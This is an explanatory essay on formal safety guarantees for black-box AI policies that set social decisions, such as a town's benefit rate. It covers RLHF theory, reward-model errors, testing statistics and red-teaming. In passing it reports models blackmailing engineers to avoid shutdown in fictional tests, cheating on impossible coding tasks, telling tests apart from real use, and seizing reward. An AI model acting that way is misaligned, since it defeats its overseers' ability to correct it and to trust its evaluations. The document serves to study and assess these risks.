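# Formal safety guarantees for black-box AI policies that make social decisions

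## What it means to guarantee that a policy is safe for a society

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system will not cause a specified kind of harm as long as certain stated assumptions hold. Engineers have such proofs for small, critical pieces of software. It is a newer and harder question whether such a proof is possible for an AI system that sets tax rates or benefits for a whole population, when nobody can read the system's inner workings or be sure what it is optimizing for. The question belongs partly to computer science and partly to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

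*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) states mathematically what it means to guarantee that a policy is safe for a society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer, computer scientists at ETH Zürich, start from how parliaments work now, where a small group of representatives makes educated guesses because it receives more economic data and individual pleas than it can take in. In theory, in their view, a government has to predict where each possible action would take society and then pick the one that is best for welfare. An AI system could use far more information for both tasks, but existing alignment methods, which developers use to make AI behave as people intend, come with no formal guarantee of safety.

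The gap that existed in 2024 remains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that techniques for putting numerical bounds on bad behaviour cannot yet give strong assurance about the most advanced systems.

### A town that hands over one decision

A town of one million people might pay a benefit to residents in need and let an AI system set the rate each year at low, middle or high. The rule the system follows is its policy. For each situation the town might be in (such as a given number of people out of work and amount of money in reserve), the policy gives the action to take or the probability of each action. A policy can be as simple as a by-law that sets the high rate whenever unemployment passes 8 percent, or it can be a large neural network that takes in ten thousand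 pages of statistics and returns a rate.

Anyone can inspect the by-law, but the network is a black box. The council can see what goes in and which rate comes out, but not why. The network's developers don't understand it much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, lists the poorly understood inner workings of models among the reasons AI risks are hard to manage.

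Developers usually train a policy to maximise a reward or minimise a loss, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that nothing guarantees this objective represents the interests of people at large. For example, a town that scores its policy by how few people are on its poverty register could end up with one that keeps benefits low, because people stop registering when there is little to register for. Even a well-chosen objective may not be enough. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn that a system can fail to adopt the goal its developers specified, and that one way to maximise a reward is to seize control of whatever gives it out. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a system's behaviour but that the system does not reveal.

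Alignment methods are supposed to deal with this. The best known is training on human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs and the system learns to produce more of what they rate highly. Many definitions of alignment include goals and values as well as behaviour. But the *Singapore Consensus* explains that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice the research deals only with behaviour.

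Requiring that a policy "behaves as people intend" leaves open whether what they intend is safe for a town and whose intentions count. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to equating a system's safety with its doing what was intended. If the council intends a cut that will ruin people, a perfectly aligned system will make the cut. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats aligning any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person as a problem of social choice, one that training on human feedback largely sidesteps.

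Each resident has a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how satisfied they are with the state of the town. A social welfare function, which could be a plain average, combines the million utilities into one figure for the year. Welfare in the first year after a decision counts in full, and its weight is multiplied by the discount factor γ, here 0.9, for each year after that. The town's score is the sum of these weighted figures. A town in which everyone is perfectly satisfied forever therefore scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the worst possible town scores 0. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an AI system as aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximize the expected value of this sum. The council accepts a probability of failure δ of 0.05.

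### Judging a system before it acts

Berdoz and Wattenhofer know only of *a posteriori* measures of alignment, under which a system counts as aligned until someone sees it misbehave. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is a posteriori even when it happens months before release, because the evidence comes from watching the system act. *A priori* evidence would show that the system is safe before it acts at all.

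Their case for demanding it begins with an analogy. A society would not trust a human policymaker with hidden motives and no track record, so it would distrust a machine in the same position, all the more because a deceptive AI agent is hard to hold to account. The analogy seems weaker than they make it. Voters elect newcomers all the time and know little about their motives. This is bearable mostly because courts, budgets and the next election limit what a newcomer can do, which suggests that limits on action could do some of the work that Berdoz and Wattenhofer want a verifiable objective to do. (Their own fallback, a filter on the actions of a black-box policy, goes that way.)

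Their other argument, which does not depend on the analogy, is that a single bad action can outweigh every benefit the system has brought. Suppose average satisfaction in the town would be 0.60 without the AI policy, and the policy raises it to 0.62. After ten good years, one badly chosen rate empties the town's reserves and leaves satisfaction at 0.30 permanently. On the scale from 0 to 10, the ten good years added 0.13. The collapse subtracts 1.05, eight times as much, even after a decade of discounting. A council judging the policy by its results would have seen only good ones before the collapse.

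*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same point about the whole field. A score of 99.9 percent on a benchmark is less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. Capable systems are also harder to test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior during a test may be weak evidence of good behavior in real use.

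An "a priori" guarantee here can rest on observation, unlike a priori knowledge in philosophy, but the council studies the town instead of the machine. Nobody can know in advance that a benefit rate is safe without knowing how benefit rates affect the town. Berdoz and Wattenhofer put that knowledge into a world model, which gives the probability of each next state of society after each action. They allow the knowledge to come from data, expertise, rules of thumb or any mixture of these.

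### What a guarantee contains

Each kind of evidence would let a council put a different statement in its minutes. With a test result, it could write, "In 1,000 simulated years, the policy never chose a rate that took the town below the welfare floor." With a statistical bound, it could write, "If real years come from the same mix as the simulated ones, we can be 95 percent confident that the policy makes such a choice in fewer than 0.3 percent of them." With a proof, it could write, "If our model of the town is wrong by no more than this stated amount, the policy's choice in any situation has at least a 95 percent probability of keeping the town at or above the welfare floor."

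The first sentence only states a fact about the past. The second goes beyond what was observed, which makes it less certain, as Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car. If the car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even "probably" overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass this test 37 percent of the time. With 95 percent confidence, the test only rules out rates above about three per million. The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. Once human drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and then the test result no longer applies. Benefit rates have the same problem, because residents change their behavior in response to them.

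Only the third sentence covers situations that nobody has tried. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), make this their main argument for formal verification, which they say can prove the absence of bugs as well as their presence. But what a proof guarantees depends on its terms, so each term needs to be examined separately.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its actions leave society with an expected best achievable future welfare of at least some floor ω. "Best achievable" means that a good policy could still bring society up to the floor from wherever it lands, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy in office will. The expectation also averages over luck, so an unlucky society can end up below the floor even when the guarantee holds.

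Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition applies to any current state of society, but in practice a guarantee covers only the situations that the world model can represent. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every potential future effect that bears on safety. If the town's model cannot represent the closure of the town's largest employer, the proof provides no guarantee for the year the employer closes.

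A probability of failure means little unless one knows how many decisions it covers. In the 2024 definition, δ applies to each situation in which the policy acts, so for the town it is 5 percent per yearly decision. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one over twenty years could be as high as 64 percent. A failure means only that an action that breaches the floor may have got through, and the breach may be slight. Still, a council that took "95 percent safe" to cover all twenty years would be badly mistaken.

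A guarantee also depends on its assumptions, and a false one can ruin it without anyone noticing. Suppose the council adds a second AI system to check the first, and each misses 5 percent of bad rates. If their errors are independent, both systems miss the same bad rate only 0.25 percent of the time. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this kind of independence on 18,000 tasks, using pairs of AI agents in which one passes its work to the other. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. With that much overlap, the town's two systems would both miss about 4.7 percent of bad rates, so the second would add almost nothing. This was one experiment on one kind of handoff, and the figure may differ for other systems, but it shows that independence needs to be checked.

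seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a model of how to do this in the open. It lists what the kernel's proof takes for granted, including about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code and hardware that works as it should. People can go through those lines by hand, and have. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's list is harder going. They assume that residents' preferences stay constant, that residents can observe and evaluate entire states of society, and that the world model's error is known. A survey repeated over several years could test the first. Nobody can measure the last exactly without already having the true model of the town, as the authors acknowledge, so they suggest a conservative estimate in its place. Whoever supplies that estimate is, in effect, the person the town is trusting.

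Critics of formal verification argue that a proof about a model does not guarantee safety in the real world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a formal guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail, but no such guarantee about the landing itself. The essay estimates that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same argument more generally, saying that a world model and a proof only move the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality.

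A formal guarantee does seem to move the problem from the neural network to the model of the town's economy used in the proof. That is still worth the effort if the model is easier to inspect. The proof for the seL4 kernel achieved this by letting people check a short list of assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. A model of a town's economy may or may not be easier to inspect than a neural network, but the council can at least publish it, let economists criticize it and compare its predictions with what happened last year.

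Someone judging the town's policy would first consider what training on human feedback, tests and searches for hidden objectives establish, and then decide whether to prove something about the AI model itself or about a gatekeeper around it. They would then put the town's wishes into measurable form, either compute a policy provably close to the best or restrict the black box to provably safe actions, and bound the errors in the model of the town. Before deciding whether to deploy the policy, they would consider safeguards that don't need a model of the town and public algorithms that have already failed.

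## Checking what training on human feedback proves

Training on human feedback usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that already gives plausible outputs, collect people's judgments of those outputs, and fit a second model that predicts the judgments. They then adjust the first model until the second scores its outputs highly. For the town, the starting model might be a network that imitates the rates past councils set.

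Raters see a description of a year (9 percent unemployment and thin reserves, say) with two rates that the starting model proposed, and they pick the better one. Comparing two options is easier than putting a number on either. The second network, called the reward model, then assigns each rate in each situation a number r, its reward. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these rewards to the raters' choices:

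P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two rates have equal rewards, each should win half the time. A rate one point ahead should win 73 percent of the time, and a rate three points ahead should win 95 percent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible under the formula.

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The comparisons therefore show which rate is better, but not whether any rate is good enough. For example, the reward model may be unable to distinguish a year in which every rate would leave average satisfaction near 0.3 from one in which every rate would leave it near 0.6.

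In the last stage, developers adjust the policy π to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The weight λ sets the price of drifting away from the starting model. Developers charge this price because the reward model has only seen judgments of outputs that the starting model tends to produce. The best policy for this objective has a simple form: take the starting probability of each action, multiply it by e^(r/λ), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

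Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. Because the formula for the best policy links rewards to probabilities, developers can work out the rewards a policy implies from its probabilities, then adjust the policy until those rewards fit the raters' choices. Other methods replace many of the human judgments with a written text. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of principles, and AI feedback then reinforces the principles. In deliberative alignment, developers train a model to reason through a written safety specification before it answers. A council might like these methods because it can read and amend the text, though it still can't see how the network applies the text to a particular year.

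### What the theorems cover

Some of the mathematical results about RLHF are encouraging. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the trained policy and the best possible policy for the penalised objective above shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts. Going from 10,000 example years to 40,000 would halve the bound. The paper's simulations, on problems with 24 and 32 dimensions, showed the same rate.

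The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, such as unemployment or the size of the reserves. It also assumes what Li and colleagues call feature coverage, which means that the features of any new situation and action must be a combination of what varied in the training data, apart from a remainder that vanishes as n grows. If a factory closure changes which rate is best and no example year included a closure, this assumption fails, and adding more ordinary years won't fix it. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are available for the training prompts, so it doesn't cover the step in which a reward model infers them from comparisons.

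Li and colleagues warn that real human preferences may not be linear, and that applying their result in safety-critical areas without allowing for a misspecified model "could lead to an underestimation of alignment errors". Even if every assumption holds, the town faces a further difficulty because the gap is an average over situations. An average shortfall of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could come from a policy that is perfect in 99 years out of 100 and loses everything in the other.

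Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the supposition that true rewards are available. Part of their bound deals with the difference between the learned reward and the true one once the policy has moved away from the data. It states that

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ C × √(mean squared error of the reward model)

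The error on the right is measured on the reward model's training data. The coefficient C measures how far the policy's choices have moved from that data. It equals 1 if they haven't moved, and it grows quickly if the policy favours actions that are rare in the data.

### A small error in the wrong place

Suppose the town's reserves are nearly empty one year, and the true rewards are 0.5 for the low rate, 0.6 for the middle rate and 0 for the high rate, which would bankrupt the town. Past councils almost never set the high rate in such a year, so the starting model proposes it once in 10,000 times and otherwise proposes the other two about equally often. The reward model gives the low and middle rates their true rewards but gives the high rate a reward of 1.

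This reward model has a mean error of only 0.0001 on the training data, but a policy that simply maximises the learned reward will choose the high rate every time. The raters are unlikely to correct the model, because the high rate appears in about two comparisons out of 10,000. A thousand comparisons for this kind of year have an 82 percent chance of never including it.

The bound from Tang and colleagues gives the same answer. The root mean squared error is 0.01, and C is 100 for a policy that always picks a one-in-10,000 action. Their product is 1, so the bound allows an error as large as the full length of the scale, and the learned reward is wrong by that much.

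The penalty for drifting helps if it is strong enough. Applying the formula for the best policy to this example gives:

| Penalty weight λ | Chance of high rate | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.03 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. Someone who watched only the learned reward would pick the last row. The strong penalty in the second row avoids the collapse, but the policy still chooses the low rate 27 percent of the time, although the middle rate is better. The penalty also protects only against an error of this size. If the reward model had given the high rate a 2 instead of a 1, the policy with λ = 0.1 would choose it 99 percent of the time.

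*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) shows that this problem extends beyond one example and calls it error-regret mismatch, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. If some bad policy relies on actions that are rare enough in the data, a reward model can have low expected error while its optimal policy has high regret. The paper proves a version for RLHF with the KL penalty, which applies when, in every situation, the starting model gives some bad action a low enough probability. Its example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests in ordinary language but whose reward model was trained on almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space.

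The same paper shows that a small enough error does guarantee low regret if the data give every action in every situation a nonzero probability. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest case, and *The Perils* judges it infeasibly small for most realistic problems. In the example, the town could avoid this problem by showing raters all three rates equally often. The mistake about the high rate would then produce a mean error of 0.33, which is too large to miss. This works because there are only three rates. The network's input is ten thousand pages of statistics, and nobody can show raters every combination of figures that those pages might contain.

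These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the training test, but they don't show how often training produces one. Neural networks often do better than worst-case theory suggests, and the paper describes its findings as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. That seems the right reading for a council that wants to know how likely failure is, but if the council wants a proof, one possible bad case is enough to block it.

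### How far safety training carries over

Whether the worst case turns up in practice is a matter for experiments, and those from 2026 point in different directions.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. They largely blame the safety training data, the vast majority of which then came from ordinary chats, with no examples of a model acting through software tools. That data had been enough for models that people mainly talked to. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding from another team, in which standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it took actions, as the town's policy would.

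Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant refusing to misbehave in scenarios very like the test, but the rate of misaligned behaviour only fell from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Conversations in which the assistant only advised a user who faced a dilemma worked just as well with a small fraction of the data. Training on these conversations should also generalise better, because they resemble the test much less. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

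OpenAI has the most favourable evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's usual training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. They compared it with a model trained on only the usual data with the same amount of computation. Across 53 tests unlike its training, the new model scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average, doing better on 44 and significantly worse on three. In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. The gains disappeared when the team used the conversations from many domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead, so the choice of reward seems to have caused them.

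This is evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the training data, though the improvement can be far from complete. On a test of whether a model cheats when a coding task is impossible, health-only training raised the score from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher is better. The model still cheated a great deal, even though this is the largest gain Jagadeesh and colleagues single out from this experiment.

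Other attempts carried over less well to new situations. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the usual fine-tuning. The effect faded as the tests moved away from the training material, and when the model acted as an agent, they couldn't distinguish it from no extra training. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety may be harder to carry over than skill. They had a small language model imitate a stronger "teacher" model on customer-records tasks. One version of the teacher followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and the other ignored them. On the training tasks, the student copied both about equally well, with an error of 16.5 for the safe teacher and 15.8 for the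 unsafe one. On new tasks, the errors were 25.9 and 16.9.

Slutzky and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of control problems, that the right action can change much more sharply from task to task once safety matters, which makes it harder to learn from examples. However, their students learned by imitating a teacher rather than from comparisons, and the error measures how far a student's actions are from the teacher's, not how much harm they do. Training by reward may do better. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training a model only to do its tasks increased profitable rule-breaking, while safety training reduced it, even on new tasks that worded the permissions differently. The effect held when the limits changed from one overall allowance to a separate one for each account, which is close to what a town would want from a system that handles departmental budgets. In Plaut's *Safety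 Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety training by direct preference optimisation mostly survived later training for helpfulness, although safer models tended to be less helpful.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning showed different values in new situations, depending on which written specification they had trained on beforehand. So the town could audit every comparison its raters made and still not know what the policy would do in an unfamiliar year.

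### When the raters disagree

So far the example has had one true reward that raters more or less agree on, but in a town of a million people they will disagree. Suppose that, compared with the high rate, the low rate raises satisfaction by 0.05 for 60 percent of residents and lowers it by 0.5 for the other 40 percent. Average satisfaction is then 0.17 lower under the low rate. But if the raters mirror the population and each picks the rate that suits them, the low rate wins 60 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher and training pushes the policy towards it.

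Real raters aren't so consistent, and that helps a little. Their choices are almost random when they barely care and more consistent when they have a lot at stake, so the noise carries some information about how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes this kind of noise and studies how much welfare a method can still lose by learning from comparisons alone. It measures the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average welfare achievable with full knowledge of everyone's utilities to the average welfare of the learned policy. The paper proves a lower bound on distortion for learning from one comparison per person. A different training method, which looks for a mix of responses that no rival would beat in a vote, comes close to that bound given enough data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026)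 points out that this method's guarantee covers the whole population but not groups within it, such as the residents who need the benefit.

With more than two options, the reward model also applies a voting rule that nobody on the council chose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to people who disagree ranks the options by Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival a voter places below it. Say 55 of 100 raters rank the rates low, middle, high, and the other 45 rank them middle, high, low. The low rate beats each of the others by 55 to 45, but the middle rate wins the Borda count by 145 points to 110 because nobody puts it last. A council that believed it was following the majority would be wrong, though the middle rate may be a sensible compromise. The rule also depends on how the comparisons are collected. According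 to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF respects pairwise majorities if only one person judges each comparison.

The choice of raters also matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people who contradicted themselves more often also judged harmful content more leniently. In a simulation with few raters, counting only the consistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and counting only the inconsistent ones flipped it on 11. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that developers choose raters and handle disagreement in very different ways, often without fully explaining why.

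### The part of a guarantee that is missing

People who use these methods can fairly reply that they promised better behavior, not a proof, and that the methods deliver it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes RLHF and related methods as effective at producing models that appear helpful, harmless and honest in many standard interactions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if the target is well defined and does not change, making high-reward outputs more frequent directly improves the expected result. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent on their misalignment tests, and add that this is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". The town's present way of setting rates has no proof behind it either, and a policy with this training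 is very probably better than the same policy without it.

RLHF does have theorems, with stated assumptions and stated chances of failure, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer's complaint that alignment methods offer no formal guarantee needs qualifying. But these theorems bound an average shortfall in reward, whereas a safe policy in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sense has to keep future welfare above a floor from whatever state the town is in.

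To get from one to the other, the council would need a limit on the reward model's error for the specific rate the policy picks this year. It can't calculate that limit from the bound. Tang and colleagues note that the error in their formula is defined by the true reward, which comparisons typically don't reveal, and the coefficient C depends on which years the town will face. Even an exact reward would measure only how good this year's rate is. The usual theory of RLHF treats each decision as a problem that ends after one action, with no next state and no discount factor, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a generous rate might empty the treasury. Comparisons also determine only differences in reward, so they provide no absolute level for setting a minimum.

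The council would have to supply these pieces itself, with a world model and a welfare floor.

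## Checking what tests and red-teaming prove

A council can also ignore the policy's training, run the policy many times and count how often it fails. Suppose the policy fails with the same probability p in every trial, and no trial affects another. It then gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a failure, the council can look for the failure rate that would produce such a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

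(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators require it when a side effect never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has the side effect, the bound on its rate is 1 in 500.

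The 95 percent describes the test. If a policy fails more often than the bound, the test would catch it at least 95 percent of the time. This is not the probability that this particular policy's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how common good policies were to begin with.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the council would need 299,572 trials without a failure, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates. If a single failure turned up, it would need about 474,000. Shorter tests let bad policies through, as the chances of a clean run show:

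| True failure rate | 10 trials | 1,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how AI models respond when a tool fails very rarely. The tool was set to fail at random, at rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, with 50 trials in each of 90 test conditions. It never failed, so the models had nothing to respond to, and the results at those rates reflected only the size of the test.

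### One trial a year

The town makes one decision a year. After ten years without a failure, the upper bound on the policy's failure rate is 26 percent, so the record can't rule out a policy that fails one year in four. The council would need 59 years without a failure to get the bound below the 5 percent it accepts, and about 300,000 to get it below 1 in 100,000.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies around the clock would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, still highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, though it states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate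 this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

Butler and Finelli found one exception where testing is feasible: systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days of testing. They did not pursue this exception because flight software acts ten times a second or more. A town's policy acts once a year, so it seems to fit. At a tenth of a second per simulated year, testing it over 300,000 years would take a little over eight hours.

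The council can therefore use either real years, which are far too few, or simulated years, which are easy to generate but are evidence about the real town only if the simulator resembles it.

### What the bound takes for granted

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is only valid if the trials are independent. Real years aren't. This year's benefit rate changes next year's reserves, and a recession can last for several years. Borrowing experience from elsewhere helps less than one might hope. If 1,000 towns used the same policy for a year, the same national recession would hit them all. Kaur uses a standard correction for results that come in clusters:

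effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the thousand towns provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more towns would never raise that figure above ten. The correction is approximate, but it shows how little a single year can teach. In a simulator, the council can restore independence by starting each run afresh. It then has to count an entire simulated history as one trial, rather than each year within it.

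The trials must also come from the conditions in which the policy will work. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking test conditions to real ones, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on failures in use. Suppose the policy fails whenever the town's largest employer closes. If the simulator closes the employer in one year out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 simulated years has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, in which case the council will put the failure rate below 0.3 percent a year. If the real chance of closure is one in 30 each year, the true failure rate is 11 times that bound.

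Tests of chatbots have a similar gap. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Harmful prompts ought to differ from ordinary ones, so this comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks. For a benefit rate, the gap can also appear after the test, as residents adjust to the policy.

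Finally, the bound applies only to the system that was tested. If the vendor updates the network every spring, each new version starts with no test record. The town also changes as people age and industries leave, which can change the failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that varies over time needs even more testing, because testers must estimate it separately for each period. The bound also doesn't apply if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

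The count of failures can also be wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. A benefit cut might damage children's health in ways that only show up ten years later, and the council would record it as a success until then. If the council notices only half of its failures, it has to double the bound.

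### Why searching for failures gives no failure rate

Red-teamers deliberately search for failures, perhaps by giving the town's policy a figure with a misplaced decimal point or data for a year in which reserves and employment collapse together. This finds flaws much faster than waiting for them to turn up, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would fail in use. In engineering, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, which looks for any disturbance that makes a system fail, from estimating the probability of failure, which weights every disturbance by how likely it is. If a red team finds a failure on its fortieth attempt, the failure rate can't be taken to be 1 in 40, because the team chose those attempts to expose failures, not to reflect how often each situation occurs.

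Automated searches also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, without exploring the others, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

AI developers often report an "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this number depends heavily on how the test is run. If an attack works 1 percent of the time and testers can try it 392 times, as in one published study, they have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An earlier evaluation tried 160 supposedly harmful prompts once each on a Llama 2 model and reported a 31 percent success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and 83 percent of the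 prompts succeeded at least once. They also found that many of the prompts weren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

A search can produce a failure rate if someone knows how likely each situation is. Importance sampling does this by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then scaling the results back down. Say the employer closes in one year out of 1,000, and the council includes a closure in 500 of its 1,000 simulated years. If the policy fails in 20 of those 500 years and in none of the others, it fails in 4 percent of closures, or about one year in 25,000 overall. This estimate depends on the one-in-1,000 figure. If closures are actually ten times as common, the policy fails in about one year in 2,500.

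Kaur treats a whole red-team campaign as one trial, however many attempts it includes, because a skilled tester bases each attempt on the last. A single campaign that finds nothing can still be substantial evidence of safety. If a team would expose a dangerous policy 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag an acceptable one only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. An ordinary test at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. To learn how good its red team is, the town could plant a known flaw in a copy of the policy and see whether the team finds it. Developers often build models with known dangerous abilities for comparison, but Kaur finds that almost none report how often their testers catch these models. A team that reliably finds planted flaws might still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

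### CORE-RL's certificate for a black box

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) uses these statistics in an acceptance test for a policy whose vendor won't reveal how it works. The method, from researchers at IIT Madras and Ericsson, is designed for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

The customer defines failure for one complete run, or episode. An episode fails if the policy doesn't finish its task or if its total safety violations exceed a set limit. The definition includes both conditions because a policy could otherwise look safe by stopping early or look competent by ignoring the safety limit. The customer then runs 10,000 episodes in a simulator, starting each from a newly drawn state so that the episodes are independent.

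From the number of failures k, CORE-RL computes the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. This is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures in n episodes would have probability δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i episodes fail. With no failures, only (1 − p)^n remains on the left, which gives the formula for a clean run. CORE-RL uses 90 percent confidence, so δ is 0.1. Because it tests each policy under several levels of noise, it divides δ by the number of settings, typically nine, so that all the bounds hold at once with 90 percent confidence. A policy passes in a setting if its bound is at most 5 percent.

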